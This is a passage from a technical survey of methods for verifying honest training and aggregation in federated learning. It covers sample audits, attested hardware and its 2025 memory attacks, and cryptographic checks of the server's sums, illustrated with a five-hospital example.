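The hospitals can limit the size of every update, so that a single round is less useful to an attacker, and replay only a sample. With a limit of 3, D can move the five-hospital average by at most 0.6 per round, so it would need 167 rounds to move the model by 100. Over that many rounds, the chance of catching D rises to 81 per cent at a 1 per cent audit rate and to more than 99.9 per cent at a 5 per cent rate. Some backdoors need only a small change, and a size limit doesn't help much against those.

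The hospitals could also audit every update in the final rounds, but D could then cheat just before those rounds begin. If even one bad round is unacceptable, the hospitals must audit every update in every round.

### Retraining in the server's enclave

*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the committee with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, at the server, and the clients don't need special hardware. According to Rizzini and colleagues, each client commits to a reduced-precision version of its dataset before training. In every round, it encrypts its update and training data and uploads both to the server. The enclave retrains randomly chosen epochs (passes over the data) and accepts the update if the results match.

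Enclaves are slow at large matrix multiplications, so this one passes them to an ordinary GPU and hides the data with random masks. To multiply a private value of 12 by a weight of 3, the enclave adds a mask of 55 and sends 67. The GPU returns 67·3 = 201, and the enclave subtracts 55·3 = 165 to get 36. The enclave also shuffles the values before sending them. Li and colleagues report that their method is more than 13 times faster than earlier systems that retrain samples in an enclave. Rizzini and colleagues report that checking a client took 21.4 seconds with VGG19, a large image network. A zero-knowledge proof of training would take far longer for a network of this size.

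The system relies on the server to follow the protocol, although the server may try to learn about the data. A server working with D could presumably skip the checks on D, unless other participants can verify the random draw.

The main drawback is that clients have to share training data. With OPFL at a 1 per cent audit rate, a hospital shares about ten of 1,000 batches, split among several machines. With Li and colleagues' system, the hospital uploads its encrypted training data to the server, and only the enclave prevents the server's operator from reading it, so anyone who breaks the enclave can read the patients' records.

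## Running the training in attested hardware

In Li and colleagues' system, the enclave belongs to the server, so the hospitals have to send their records to the server. A hospital with its own trusted hardware can train where the records are, then send the server its update and a signed statement of which program ran. Depending on the design, this slows training by roughly 4 to 20 per cent, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of a single step can take minutes. But the federation has to trust the maker of the processor, and trust D not to tamper with a machine in D's own building.

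### What the processor signs

When hospital D starts the agreed program in a trusted execution environment, the processor hashes what it loads. Rizzini and colleagues write this measurement as

$$m = H(\text{code}\,\|\,\text{config}\,\|\,\text{init}),$$

where $\|$ joins values end to end and "init" is the program's initial state. The hardware then signs

$$q = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\mathrm{TEE}},\; m\,\|\,\text{nonce}\,\|\,ud).$$

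The manufacturer certifies the signing key. The nonce is a fresh random number from the verifier, and $ud$ is a field the running program can fill with its own data. Engineers call the signed statement $q$ a quote.

Hospital A checks the signature and its certificate, looks for its nonce and compares $m$ with the measurement it expects. It shouldn't take the expected value from D, so it compiles the published source code itself and hashes the result. This works only if the same source always compiles to the same file. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture, likewise compares each quote with a reference hash of its open-source program. Its measurement also covers the virtual machine, the kernel and the boot settings, since an altered operating system could interfere with an unaltered program.

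A valid quote shows that a genuine chip of a known type loaded a known program, but somebody still has to review the code. If a bug makes the program skip the last batch of every pass, all five hospitals will train incorrectly and still produce valid quotes.

The program must also tie the quote to D's update. Otherwise, D could start the approved program, collect a quote and then submit its invented 1.0. The program therefore waits until training has finished, hashes the starting model, the root of D's registered records and the resulting update together, and requests a quote with this hash in the $ud$ field. If the hash is 17 for the honest update of 0.2 and 55 for 1.0, a quote that contains 17 does not match a submission of 1.0.

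### From a whole machine to the last layers

The simplest design puts the entire client in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment large enough to hold an operating system. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (*VerifiableFL*, 2025) found that this slowed the training of the language model GPT-2 by about 4 per cent. They object that such clients attest when they start, before any training. If D skips its data cleaning in round 7, the quote from the start of the run is still valid.

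Small devices have less protected memory and computing power, so some designs protect only part of the training. *SecureFL*, by Kuznetsov, Chen and Zhao, combines Intel's SGX enclaves at the server with TrustZone, the protected area of Arm processors, on the clients' devices. According to Rizzini and colleagues, each device attests the server's enclave, and the enclave attests every device on behalf of the others. Only the last layers of the network train inside TrustZone.

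Those layers work on whatever the earlier layers pass to them. If the earlier layers turn one of D's scans into the numbers (3, 1), D could pass on (8, −1) instead, and the protected code would correctly compute a gradient from numbers that didn't come from a scan. Protecting some layers may be enough for SecureFL's main aim, which is to stop updates from leaking private information, but it only partly checks whether D did its work.

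### Sentinel: recording the training from inside

In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) leave all the training in the ordinary part of the device and put a recorder in TrustZone. Their system, Sentinel, needs reporting points added to the training program. While the program runs, the recorder logs its jumps, calls and returns, and monitors the important variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset must stay fixed. The weights may change only in the optimiser's update step, and the gradients must come from backpropagation.

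At the end of the round, the device uses its protected key to sign a hash of the log, the update and the server's challenge. Without repeating the arithmetic, the server compares the log with the path an honest run would take and excludes the update if they differ.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients and two kinds of backdoor attack. One redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and the other replaced the honest update with a harmful one without changing the program's execution path. The table shows the backdoor's success rate, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 images when each client held only half of the classes.

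| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected program | 38.5 | 99.9 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 28.3 | 0 |
| Replaced update | 67.8 | 99.9 | 93.0 | 69.0 | 26.5 | 0 |

The recorder was built to detect these two kinds of attack, which makes the zeros less surprising. By contrast, a client that relabels its images before loading them follows the normal path and changes no variable during training. Zhang and colleagues also write that Sentinel had the highest accuracy against attacks meant only to degrade the model, but the median scored slightly higher in their results for one of those tests, at 68.5 per cent against Sentinel's 67.2.

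On a Raspberry Pi, recording made training 9 to 20 per cent slower and increased memory use by less than 1 per cent. One pass over 256 images with MobileNetV3, a compact image network, took 18.2 seconds with recording and 15.2 seconds without it. The log was 119 KB, and the server checked it in 6 milliseconds.

Sentinel is designed to defend against an outsider who breaks into the training software on a device such as a drone. It relies on the added reporting code and the privileged software that manages the device's memory being intact. Hospital D administers its own computers and could presumably replace that privileged software, so Sentinel works better against hijacked devices than against dishonest owners.

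### Exclaves and signed records

Guo and colleagues start from a weakness in ordinary trusted execution environments. Researchers have repeatedly found side channels that leak the contents of their supposedly secret memory through effects such as timing. On some platforms, that memory also holds the attestation key. An attacker who reads the key can forge quotes, so the leak compromises integrity as well as secrecy.

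When a hospital trains on its own records, the other hospitals only need to know that it didn't interfere with the program. The records don't have to be hidden from the hospital itself. Guo and colleagues therefore propose the exclave, which protects the integrity of code and data but holds no secrets in software. The signing key sits in a separate security processor that software can't read, so D couldn't forge a signed record even if it read everything in its exclave's memory.

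VerifiableFL divides each round into tasks and runs each one in an exclave. For every task, the exclave produces a signed record with a hash of the code, hashes of the named inputs and hashes of the named outputs. In the hospital federation, the records for round 4 might look like this, with two-digit numbers standing in for the hashes:

| Task | Code | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains | 12 | Model 31, dataset 49 | Update 72 |
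| A adds privacy noise | 15 | Update 72 | Noisy update 18 |
| The server averages | 20 | Noisy updates 18, 63, 27, 55, 90 | Average 44 |
| The server updates the model | 23 | Average 44 | Model 86 |

The auditor builds a graph by linking two records whenever an output of one matches an input of the other. The links lead from model 86 back to the average, then to A's noisy update, A's training, and finally model 31 and dataset 49. The auditor checks the code hashes against a list of approved programs and the graph's shape against the one the specification requires.

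If D invented the update behind the 55 in the third row, no approved task has 55 as its output, and the graph has a gap. If A skips the privacy noise, its 72 appears directly among the server's inputs. If the server leaves out E, its record has four inputs instead of five. If A swaps its dataset in round 5, the 49 changes to another number. Hospital B still passes if it relabelled its scans before registering them, which Guo and colleagues don't aim to detect.

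Each record proves only that *at least one* run of the code produced this output from these inputs, so the specification has to fix the randomness, as it does for zero-knowledge proofs.

### The GPT-2 experiment and the missing firmware

In their main test, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) for ten rounds. Four clients, each with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, shared a set of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). Training throughput was less than 10 per cent lower than in the same federation without protection. Across six models, the largest drop was 11 per cent, for the small image network LeNet.

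| Part of the GPT-2 run | Time |
|---|---|
| Training | 8,659 s |
| Privacy noise | 1,176 s |
| Averaging | 50 s |
| Updating the model | 29 s |
| Coordination and communication | 1,983 s |

Rizzini and colleagues list 866 seconds per round for VerifiableFL's training claim, which matches a tenth of the figure in the first row. This is therefore the time for the training itself, which the hospitals would have to do anyway, rather than extra time spent producing evidence. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took 0.7 seconds. Checking each block of the dataset against its Merkle tree was slower and cut disk read speed by 62 per cent.

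Auditing is quick too. An ordinary virtual machine took 19 seconds to check all the signatures and build the graph from 162 MB of artificial records, covering 100 clients and 1,000 rounds. Guo and colleagues also added a task that removes toxic text from each client's data before training. This task took 257 seconds, about 2 per cent of the run, and lets an auditor check, without seeing the text, that the cleaning happened.

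No processor offers true exclaves, so Guo and colleagues ran the experiment on an imitation built with AMD's SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP comes close, since its security processor already signs quotes with a key that never leaves it. But a program on SEV-SNP needs a secret key to communicate with that processor. An exclave would use a protected memory page instead, which requires changes to AMD's proprietary firmware. Guo and colleagues imitated this missing part with a virtual security module in a more privileged layer of the same virtual machine. They describe the guarantees as slightly weaker than those of true exclaves and the speed as similar. Builders can use this version today, but AMD or another manufacturer would have to implement the design that the security argument describes.

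### Google's keyboard: attested training at the server

The largest deployment uses attested hardware at the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) described an architecture that lets outsiders verify the privacy of computations on phone data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses it in production to train models for its Gboard keyboard.

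Each phone in this system encrypts its training data and uploads it instead of training locally. The upload includes an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the software of the service that manages the keys. That service runs in trusted hardware and releases a decryption key only to a machine whose measurements match the policy. The main machine runs the approved program and checks the attestation of every other machine before giving it work.

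Anyone can read the log, even without a participating phone. It contains the full Python program for each training job and the hashes of the software that runs the program. Anyone can rebuild that software from open source code. An auditor can therefore check how much noise the program adds and whether it enforces the promised limit on privacy loss. Google can load some parameters and processing rules at run time without publishing them, so the auditor has to confirm from the program that no choice of these could break the privacy guarantee.

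The guarantee covers what happens to the data, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true. A phone can still upload invented text, but it can't submit an invented update, because the server's hardware computes all the updates. Whether this still counts as federated learning depends on the definition. In 2024, Google changed its definition from one based on where the training happens to one based on clients' control over their data.

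Moving the work off the phones had practical benefits. For a Japanese language model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, with no significant change in typing speed or how often people corrected the suggestions. The models are small so far, with at most 10 million parameters.

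### Restarting an enclave from an old state

Google's key service also tracks each job's progress. If a job publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Attestation alone can't enforce this, because an old saved state comes from the same approved program as a new one.

Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, explain how a server could learn a client's private update by restarting the enclave from an old state. Suppose, counting in tenths, that the enclave's noise for round 4 is 7. The server runs the round with E's update of 40 and several fake clients that submit zero, and gets 47. It then restarts the enclave from the state before round 4, runs the round with only the fake clients, and gets 7. The difference, 40, is E's update.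 Redrawing the noise after every restart isn't enough, because the training methods in the paper reuse earlier noise in later rounds to keep the total noise small.

Their remedy uses a small enclave and the clients. In each round, the enclave sends a signed proof of its current state to randomly chosen clients, who act as auditors, and it completes the aggregation only after they approve that state. To get an old state accepted, the server would need enough of the chosen auditors to be clients it controls. If it controls a tenth of the clients and needs eight such auditors, the chance is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. A real federation needs more auditors because some may go offline. A federation of five hospitals doesn't need random selection, since all five can check every state.

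Takagi and Hasegawa prefer this to storing the state in a cluster of trusted machines, which puts much more code inside the hardware and can lose the state if most of the machines crash. Their method relies on a certified list of clients that limits the share of corrupt ones. Their security proof also assumes that the enclave keeps its secrets.

### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers weakened that assumption by publishing three attacks on the memory of machines with trusted hardware. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail followed within weeks, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it was the first to work on the newer DDR5. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* says that the attacker places a device between the processor and the memory and analyses the data that passes through.

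*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* traces all three attacks to the use of deterministic encryption, which always produces the same encrypted value for the same content under the same key. If 10 always turns into 73, someone watching the memory can tell when the 10 returns, and may be able to put an old 73 back in place of a newer value. Encryption that mixes in fresh randomness each time would prevent this.

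TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two technologies behind Google's system. In some cases these were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. TEE.fail also used such keys to bypass the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors. With a stolen attestation key, D could skip the training and sign a quote attesting that the approved program had produced 1.0 from D's registered records. The signature would be genuine, and even a verifier who insists on the latest updates would accept it.

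If the hospitals accept quotes from any genuine chip, D can forge them with one key leaked anywhere in the world. The hospitals can reduce this risk by registering their five chips in advance, but D could still attack its own chip. Exclaves might resist better because their signing key never enters main memory, but an attacker who could put old values back into memory would still undermine the integrity they are meant to protect. Guo and colleagues exclude advanced physical attacks from their threat model because of the expense and expertise involved.

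Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail with security advisories. All three attacks need physical access to the machine, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel. These requirements are hard for a remote intruder to meet, but not for a participant who owns the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) comments that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

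In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), published shortly before TEE.fail, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. It still considers the technology a significant extra layer of defence, because it can make attacks by the host or by other users of the same machine harder. This supports using attested hardware alongside other safeguards, but gives little support for a federation relying on it alone.

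### Verification, or trust in a manufacturer

Guo and colleagues present hardware evidence as an alternative to trust. Users of a federated model would otherwise have to rely on the reputation of the server and every hospital, but hardware evidence lets an auditor check each task against a signed record, however many participants are dishonest. It also fits Korneev and Ramon's definition, which does not specify the kind of evidence. Cryptographic proofs can depend on trust too, as in zkPPFL, where one party runs the secret set-up.

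Rizzini and colleagues are more sceptical, because the evidence convinces only verifiers who accept the manufacturer as an authority. The hospitals can inspect the program, but they can't check whether the chip protects its key as the manufacturer claims. The chance of accepting a false statement also depends on D's skill, budget and access to the machine, which is not the case with a sound cryptographic proof.

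The sceptics are right about the last link of the chain, but the earlier links are still checked. Five hospitals that use attested hardware replace trust in one another with trust in a company that has no stake in their model, which is probably a good exchange. Attested hardware also makes fraud harder to excuse, because D could blame an invented 1.0 on a software error but could hardly do the same for a device between its processor and its memory.

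The hospitals can keep D away from the machines by renting them from a cloud provider. But the patients' records then leave the hospitals, and the provider has the physical access that D had. The hardware must then also keep data secret, so exclaves are no longer enough. If the machines stay in the hospitals, an auditor can visit and re-run a random sample of the attested steps on separate equipment. A forged quote for 1.0 passes every signature check, but re-running that step still gives 0.2.

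## Checking the server's aggregation

Re-running a training step can expose hospital D, but the server can still misreport the total by omitting, replacing or adding an update. Averaging takes only addition and a division, so the hospitals can check it with far less computation than training, and without special hardware or a general proof system.

### The basic check

The hospitals express their updates in tenths, as 9, 10, 11, 10 and 40. Each hospital picks a random number $r$, commits to its update $x$ as $g^x h^r$, signs the commitment and sends it to the server and the other hospitals.

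| Hospital | Update | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | $g^{9}h^{4}$ |
| B | 10 | 7 | $g^{10}h^{7}$ |
| C | 11 | 2 | $g^{11}h^{2}$ |
| D | 10 | 5 | $g^{10}h^{5}$ |
| E | 40 | 3 | $g^{40}h^{3}$ |
| All five | 80 | 21 | $g^{80}h^{21}$ |

The server announces the two totals, 80 and 21. Each hospital multiplies the five commitments and checks that the product equals $g^{80}h^{21}$. With secure aggregation, the hospitals mask their random numbers the same way as their updates, so the server learns only the totals.

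If the server leaves out E, its totals are 40 and 18, and $g^{40}h^{18}$ doesn't match the product. The check also fails if the server changes or adds an update. D's invented value of 10 passes the check because D committed to that number and the server added it correctly.

The check also depends on who chose $g$ and $h$. Suppose the server chose them and knows that $h=g^8$. It can then leave out E and announce 40 and 26. Since $40+8\cdot26$ and $80+8\cdot21$ both equal 248, the false totals match the product. The hospitals can prevent this by deriving $h$ from the hash of an agreed phrase, so that nobody knows how it relates to $g$.

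A failed check doesn't show who cheated. If D commits to 10 but sends a masked 15, an honest server announces 85 and the check fails. The hospitals can rule out this mismatch by having each client prove that its commitment and its masked update contain the same number. According to Rizzini and colleagues, clients in ACORN, the secure-aggregation protocol with range proofs, already do this.

A real update has many parameters, but one commitment can cover them all if each parameter has its own public element, as in $g_1^{x_1}g_2^{x_2}\cdots g_d^{x_d}h^r$. The commitment stays a few dozen bytes long, although computing it takes longer as the model grows. If the hospitals have different numbers of records, each multiplies its update by its record count before committing, and also commits to the count.

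### Redundant totals

In redundant aggregation, the server adds up the clients' updates and also a second set of numbers, which the clients derive from those updates using a secret. Korneev and Ramon describe one such scheme, VerSA, in which all the clients share secret vectors, use them to turn each update into a second input, and check that the two totals are consistent.

In a simple version, the secrets are 3 and 5, and a hospital with update $x$ also sends $3x+5$. The second numbers are 32, 35, 38, 35 and 125, which add up to 265. The hospitals check that this equals $3\cdot80+5\cdot5$. If the server announced 100 instead of 80, it would have to announce 325 as the second total, which it can't calculate without the secrets.

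The server must not see the individual hospitals' numbers, because it could work out both secrets from A's 9 and 32 and B's 10 and 35. Totals from two rounds would also reveal them, so the secrets have to change every round. The hospitals also need to know who took part. If the server leaves out E, the totals are 40 and 140. Hospitals that expect five participants calculate 145 and reject the result, but if they believe E dropped out, they calculate 140 and accept it.

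VerifyNet combines redundant totals with a homomorphic hash, which lets clients compare the hash of a total with the hashes of its parts. Each client sends five extra values with its update, the server adds these up too, and the clients check the results. The overhead of checking grows at the same rate in VerifyNet and VerSA, but VerSA's developers found that theirs was orders of magnitude lower.

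*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) divides the work between two servers, which must reconstruct the total and its check value together. Each server sees only random-looking shares, so it can forge a result only by guessing. If the protocol uses 32-bit numbers, the chance of a successful guess is at most about one in four billion. This guarantee assumes the servers don't collude.

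### Homomorphic hashes and many rounds at once

VeriFL uses a homomorphic hash on its own. The hash of a sum equals the product of the hashes of its terms, so the check works like the one with commitments. Clients exchange hashes of their updates, multiply them, and compare the result with the hash of the server's total. The server does almost no extra work.

VeriFL can also check many rounds at once. Suppose the correct totals are 80 in round 4 and 75 in round 5, but the server announces 85 and 70. Adding the rounds together would hide the fraud, because both pairs add up to 155. The clients therefore multiply each round's total by a random coefficient before adding. With coefficients of 3 and 7, the correct totals give $3\cdot80+7\cdot75=765$, and the announced ones give 745. The clients don't need to know the correct totals, because they can do the same calculation on the hashes.

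The clients must draw the coefficients only after the server has announced all the totals, as with the random challenges in a zero-knowledge proof. If the server had the coefficients beforehand, it could announce false totals, such as 87 and 72, that also give 765.

For a model with $d$ parameters and one check every $k$ rounds, Korneev and Ramon give the hashing work per round as order $d/k$. This seems to count only the hashing of totals. Each hospital must still hash its own update every round, because it has to publish that hash before the server announces the total. With one check every ten rounds, a hospital computes 11 hashes over those ten rounds instead of 20. The saving is useful, but fraud in the first round may go unnoticed until the tenth, and the hospitals would then have to retrain from the first. Korneev and Ramon note that other systems based on homomorphic hashes or commitments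 could use the same method.

### A check value inside the update

*VFL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which each client hides a secret check value in its encrypted update. A key generator gives each client its own check value and the sum of all the clients' values.

The full system uses curves through at least three points, but a straight line shows the idea. Suppose the hospitals' check values are 12, 15, 8, 20 and 45, which add up to 100. Hospital A draws a line through its update, 9, at position 0 and its check value, 12, at position 1. It sends the server only the line's heights at positions 2 and 3, which are 15 and 18. The other hospitals do the same, and the server adds the heights at each position to get 120 and 140.

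The hospitals draw the line through these two totals. Its height is 100 at position 1, as it should be, and 80 at position 0, which is the total update. If the server leaves out E, its totals are 70 and 85, and the line's height at position 1 is 55, so the check fails.

The server doesn't know the positions. If it did, it could announce 130 and 160, which still give 100 at position 1 but a false total of 70 at position 0. The real system also masks each update and splits it into random parts. The server never learns the total, which suits clients who don't want the server to have the finished model.

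With VFL, checking the server's total takes the same time however many clients take part. With 20 clients and a model of 1.2 million parameters, it took 0.33 seconds, compared with 14.6 seconds for an earlier signature-based scheme. Encrypting the update took another 1.4 seconds and decrypting the total took 1 second. VFL sends no more data than ordinary federated learning.

The drawback is that every client has to take part in every round. If E loses its connection, the line has height 55 at position 1, just as if the server had left E out. VFL therefore suits five hospitals with reliable connections better than thousands of phones.

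### zkFL: proving the sum

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) requires the server to prove that it added up the clients' updates correctly. Each client commits separately to every parameter of its update, signs the commitments and sends them to the server, along with the update and the random numbers used to make the commitments. The server then proves in zero knowledge that the commitments contain the updates, that the total is the sum of the updates, and that the clients' signatures are valid. Anyone with the commitments and the proof can check this without seeing an update. However, the server sees every update, and Wang and colleagues leave attacks on the clients' privacy for later work.

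| Image network | Parameters | Proving, per round | Checking, per round | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 299 KB |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 55 minutes | 27 minutes | 628 KB |

Over fifty rounds with ResNet50, proving and checking would take 68 hours. Each client also has to compute its commitments, which took 10 to 20 minutes per round for ResNet18. The proofs are small, but each ResNet50 client has to upload nearly 500 MB of commitments. Using one commitment for the whole update would greatly reduce the upload, but not the computing time.

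Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that checking takes only half as long as proving, since the server has more computing power than the clients. Checking still takes 27 minutes, which is long for a sum, because the checking time of the proof system, Halo2, grows in proportion to the computation. Rizzini and colleagues report that VerifBFL, using the newer system Nova, proved the aggregation of five small digit-recognition models in 2.2 seconds and checked the proof in 0.5 seconds.

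The five hospitals probably don't need the proof, because checking it requires everyone's commitments, which they could simply multiply as in the basic check. A proof is more useful if the server does something more complicated than adding. Korneev and Ramon consider redundant totals and homomorphic hashes unsuitable for such computations.

In zkFL's published protocol, the server sends the clients the total, a commitment to it and the proof, but not the sum of the random numbers. Without that sum, a client can't check that the total it received is the one in the commitment, so the server could give a valid proof for 80 and send the clients 60. An implementer should add a step in which the server also sends the sum and each client makes this check.

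### Who can check, and how the costs grow

The table shows how the extra work per round grows with the number of clients $n$ and the number of parameters $d$, according to Korneev and Ramon. For VeriFL, $k$ is the number of rounds per check.

| System | Who can check | Client computation | Server computation | Extra data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerSA | Clients | $d$ | $nd$ | $d$ |
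| VerifyNet | Clients | $d$ | $nd$ | $d$ |
| VeriFL | Anyone with the hashes and totals | $n+d/k$ | Constant | $n$ |
| VFL | Clients | $d$ | Constant | Constant |
| zkFL | Anyone with the commitments and the proof | $nd$ | $nd$ | Constant |

The last entry for zkFL evidently leaves out the commitments, whose size grows with $d$. A federation of hospitals has few clients and a large model, so $d$ matters more than $n$. But each hospital has to send an update of size $d$ anyway, so even VerSA's extra data increases the total only by a constant factor. The choice of scheme probably depends more on whether a regulator may need to check the sums later, which would rule out VerSA, VerifyNet and VFL.

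### Old updates with valid signatures

In SVeriFL and similar schemes, each client signs its update, and the server combines the signatures to show that the total contains only values the clients signed. Korneev and Ramon point out that the server can still use values the clients signed in earlier rounds.

Suppose E sent 25 in round 3 and 40 in round 4. In round 4, the server adds E's old 25 to the other hospitals' new updates and announces 65, so the average is 1.3 instead of 1.6. All five signatures are genuine, and the number of updates is correct. The server also has more options with every round. After ten rounds, it has ten signed values from each hospital and can choose whichever of the 100,000 combinations gives the total that suits it best.

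zkFL has a similar weakness, because the commitments that clients sign carry no round number. Hospital E would notice the substitution if it looked for its new commitment among those in the proof. A regulator who doesn't know which commitment is new would accept the old one.

VFL appears to have this problem too. As Fu and colleagues describe it, clients receive their check values once, before training starts. If the server returns round 3's encrypted total again in round 4, the check value is still 100 and the masks still cancel, so the hospitals accept an old update as new.

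E can prevent this by signing its commitment together with the round's context, so that its signature on 25 is valid only for round 3. When a server combines signatures, the check must also confirm that they are all for the same round. In VFL, the clients would need new check values each round.

A round number alone isn't enough if the server can repeat a round. It could claim round 4 had crashed, ask E to train again, and choose between the two updates E signed for that round. Each attempt therefore needs its own identifier, and the hospitals have to agree on which attempt counts.

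### One log for everyone

The server can also give different hospitals different results. It could tell A that E had dropped out and give it a total of 40, and tell E that A had dropped out and give it a total of 71. Each total is correct for the participants the server named, so a check like VerSA's would pass at both hospitals. They would then start the next round from different models, and the server could use that difference to isolate one hospital's update despite secure aggregation.

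A shared log prevents this. For each round, the server adds a single entry listing the participants, their commitments, the total and a hash of the new model. A hospital trains only on a model whose hash matches the entry. If A and E read the same log, at least one of them will find that its model doesn't match. Hospitals should also be able to post their own commitments. If E's commitment for round 4 is in the log, the server can't claim that E never submitted one.

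The hospitals must be sure that they all see the same log. Each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. After each round, the five hospitals send one another the latest hash, which is only 32 bytes long. If the server also signs its entries, two different signed entries for round 4 prove that it cheated.

### What a blockchain adds

Many computers jointly maintain a blockchain, so no single operator can rewrite it or show different versions to different readers. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish passive from active uses. In passive use, the blockchain only stores commitments and model hashes for later inspection. In active use, programs on the blockchain check proofs or add up the updates themselves, and can reject a false result before anyone trains on it.

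Storage is expensive on a public blockchain. Wang and colleagues calculate that storing a 1 MB model on Ethereum would take at least 625 million gas, while a 32-byte hash takes 20,000. In the blockchain version of zkFL, the computers that run the blockchain store only the hash of the committed total. They also check the proof, which saves clients the 27 minutes of checking. For zkFDL, a similar system, Rizzini and colleagues report that checking the aggregation of a small activity classifier takes 1.4 million gas for 10 clients and 1.8 million for 20.

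Clients also have to wait until the entry is final. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin, so fifty rounds would take about 12.5 extra hours on Ethereum and 50 on Bitcoin.

The computers that run the blockchain also do work that comparisons of overhead usually leave out. Every computer repeats the same calculations in systems like Bitcoin, while a smaller group of validators does so in systems like Ethereum. The guarantee holds only if enough of those running the calculations are honest. Korneev and Ramon cite one blockchain-based federation, by Fang, Guo and colleagues, that requires honest participants to hold 70 per cent of the stake, the money that validators put at risk.

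Kalapaaking and colleagues combine a blockchain with trusted hardware. Each node aggregates the updates in its own enclave, and the nodes then agree on the result. Rizzini and colleagues report that aggregating 40 updates to the image network VGG16 took 2.7 seconds. That is much faster than zkFL, but the hospitals have to trust the hardware.

Korneev and Ramon doubt that federations of known institutions need a blockchain, because at least one party usually has an interest in the result and can coordinate the work. The five hospitals can get the same protection against conflicting results by exchanging hashes. A blockchain makes more sense if outsiders need a public record, or if the participants don't know one another well enough to agree on who keeps the log.

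### When the server works with a client

Korneev and Ramon found no system that stops the server and a client from getting around the check by colluding. For nine of the 15 systems with a server or blockchain nodes, they made this judgement themselves because the papers didn't address the question.

Collusion with the server defeats some of the systems. Every VerSA client knows the secrets 3 and 5, so if D tells the server, the server can announce any total with a matching second total. VFL's clients all know the secret positions, and D could reveal those. Fu and colleagues consider collusion only as a threat to privacy, and show that the other clients' updates stay hidden as long as at least two clients don't collude.

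VerSA's developers justified leaving out collusion by citing an impossibility result from *Multi-Client Verifiable Computation with Stronger Security Guarantees* (Gordon, Katz and colleagues, 2015). The result concerns a setting that Choi, Katz and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation* (2013), in which clients with little computing power hand a joint calculation to an untrusted server without communicating with one another. Gordon, Katz and colleagues assume that each client sends the server one message per calculation and gets one back. They proved that no protocol in this setting can guarantee both correct results and private inputs for functions in general if the server colludes with a client. This holds even if that client follows the protocol and only shares what it knows with the server, and even with a trusted set-up.

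Once the server has the honest clients' messages and D's keys, it can repeat the calculation with as many inputs for D as it likes. Suppose the hospitals want the median. With 0 as D's input, the median is 10, and with 100 it is 11, so the colluders learn two of the other hospitals' updates. Gordon and colleagues' definition allows this leak but requires that the colluders learn nothing beyond such results. The honest clients' messages would then act as a scrambled program that anyone can run without being able to understand it. Cryptographers had already proved that no method can scramble every program in this way.

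Korneev and Ramon argue that the result need not apply to federated learning, because clients there can exchange messages or take part in an interactive proof. For example, if all five hospitals commit to their inputs before the calculation starts, D can't try out several. Gordon and colleagues themselves note that standard techniques solve the problem of repeated inputs once the parties can interact.

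The result may also not apply to a federation that needs only a sum, because it covers functions in general. The colluders learn nothing new by trying different inputs for D in a sum, because they always find that the other four updates add up to 70. The result also applies only when inputs must be private. Gordon and colleagues point out that without privacy, succinct proofs allow verification against any combination of colluding parties, though these proofs rest on stronger assumptions than most cryptography.

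The basic check with commitments is more robust than VerSA or VFL because it doesn't depend on a secret that all the clients share. If $g$ and $h$ are sound and the hospitals exchange signed commitments directly, nothing D could tell the server would make a false sum pass. The main remaining risk is that D signs two different commitments for the same round, but the shared log would expose this.

Newer work such as *PRoVeFL* explicitly addresses collusion, tolerating it as long as one server is honest. With two servers, each publishes a value that the other checks against the clients' commitments, and both are needed to decrypt the total. If one leaves out E, the other finds the mismatch and withholds its part of the decryption, so the hospitals get no model instead of a false one. This means that one dishonest server can halt the training.

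Even if a check withstands collusion, a colluding hospital can still change the total by changing its own update. If the server wants a total of 60 instead of 80, D can commit to −10 instead of 10. The server then adds the five numbers correctly, and every check on the aggregation passes. To prevent this, the hospitals need a rule about which updates the server may admit, and a way to apply it without seeing the updates.

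## Proving that a filter was applied to hidden updates

The hospitals could use a statistical filter as their admission rule and require proof that it was applied. The filter works no better or worse than before, but nobody has to trust the party that ran it. If the rule checks each update separately, as a size limit does, each client can prove that its own hidden update complies. A rule such as Krum compares updates with one another, so the server has to prove that it selected and averaged them as declared.

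### A length limit on three hidden numbers

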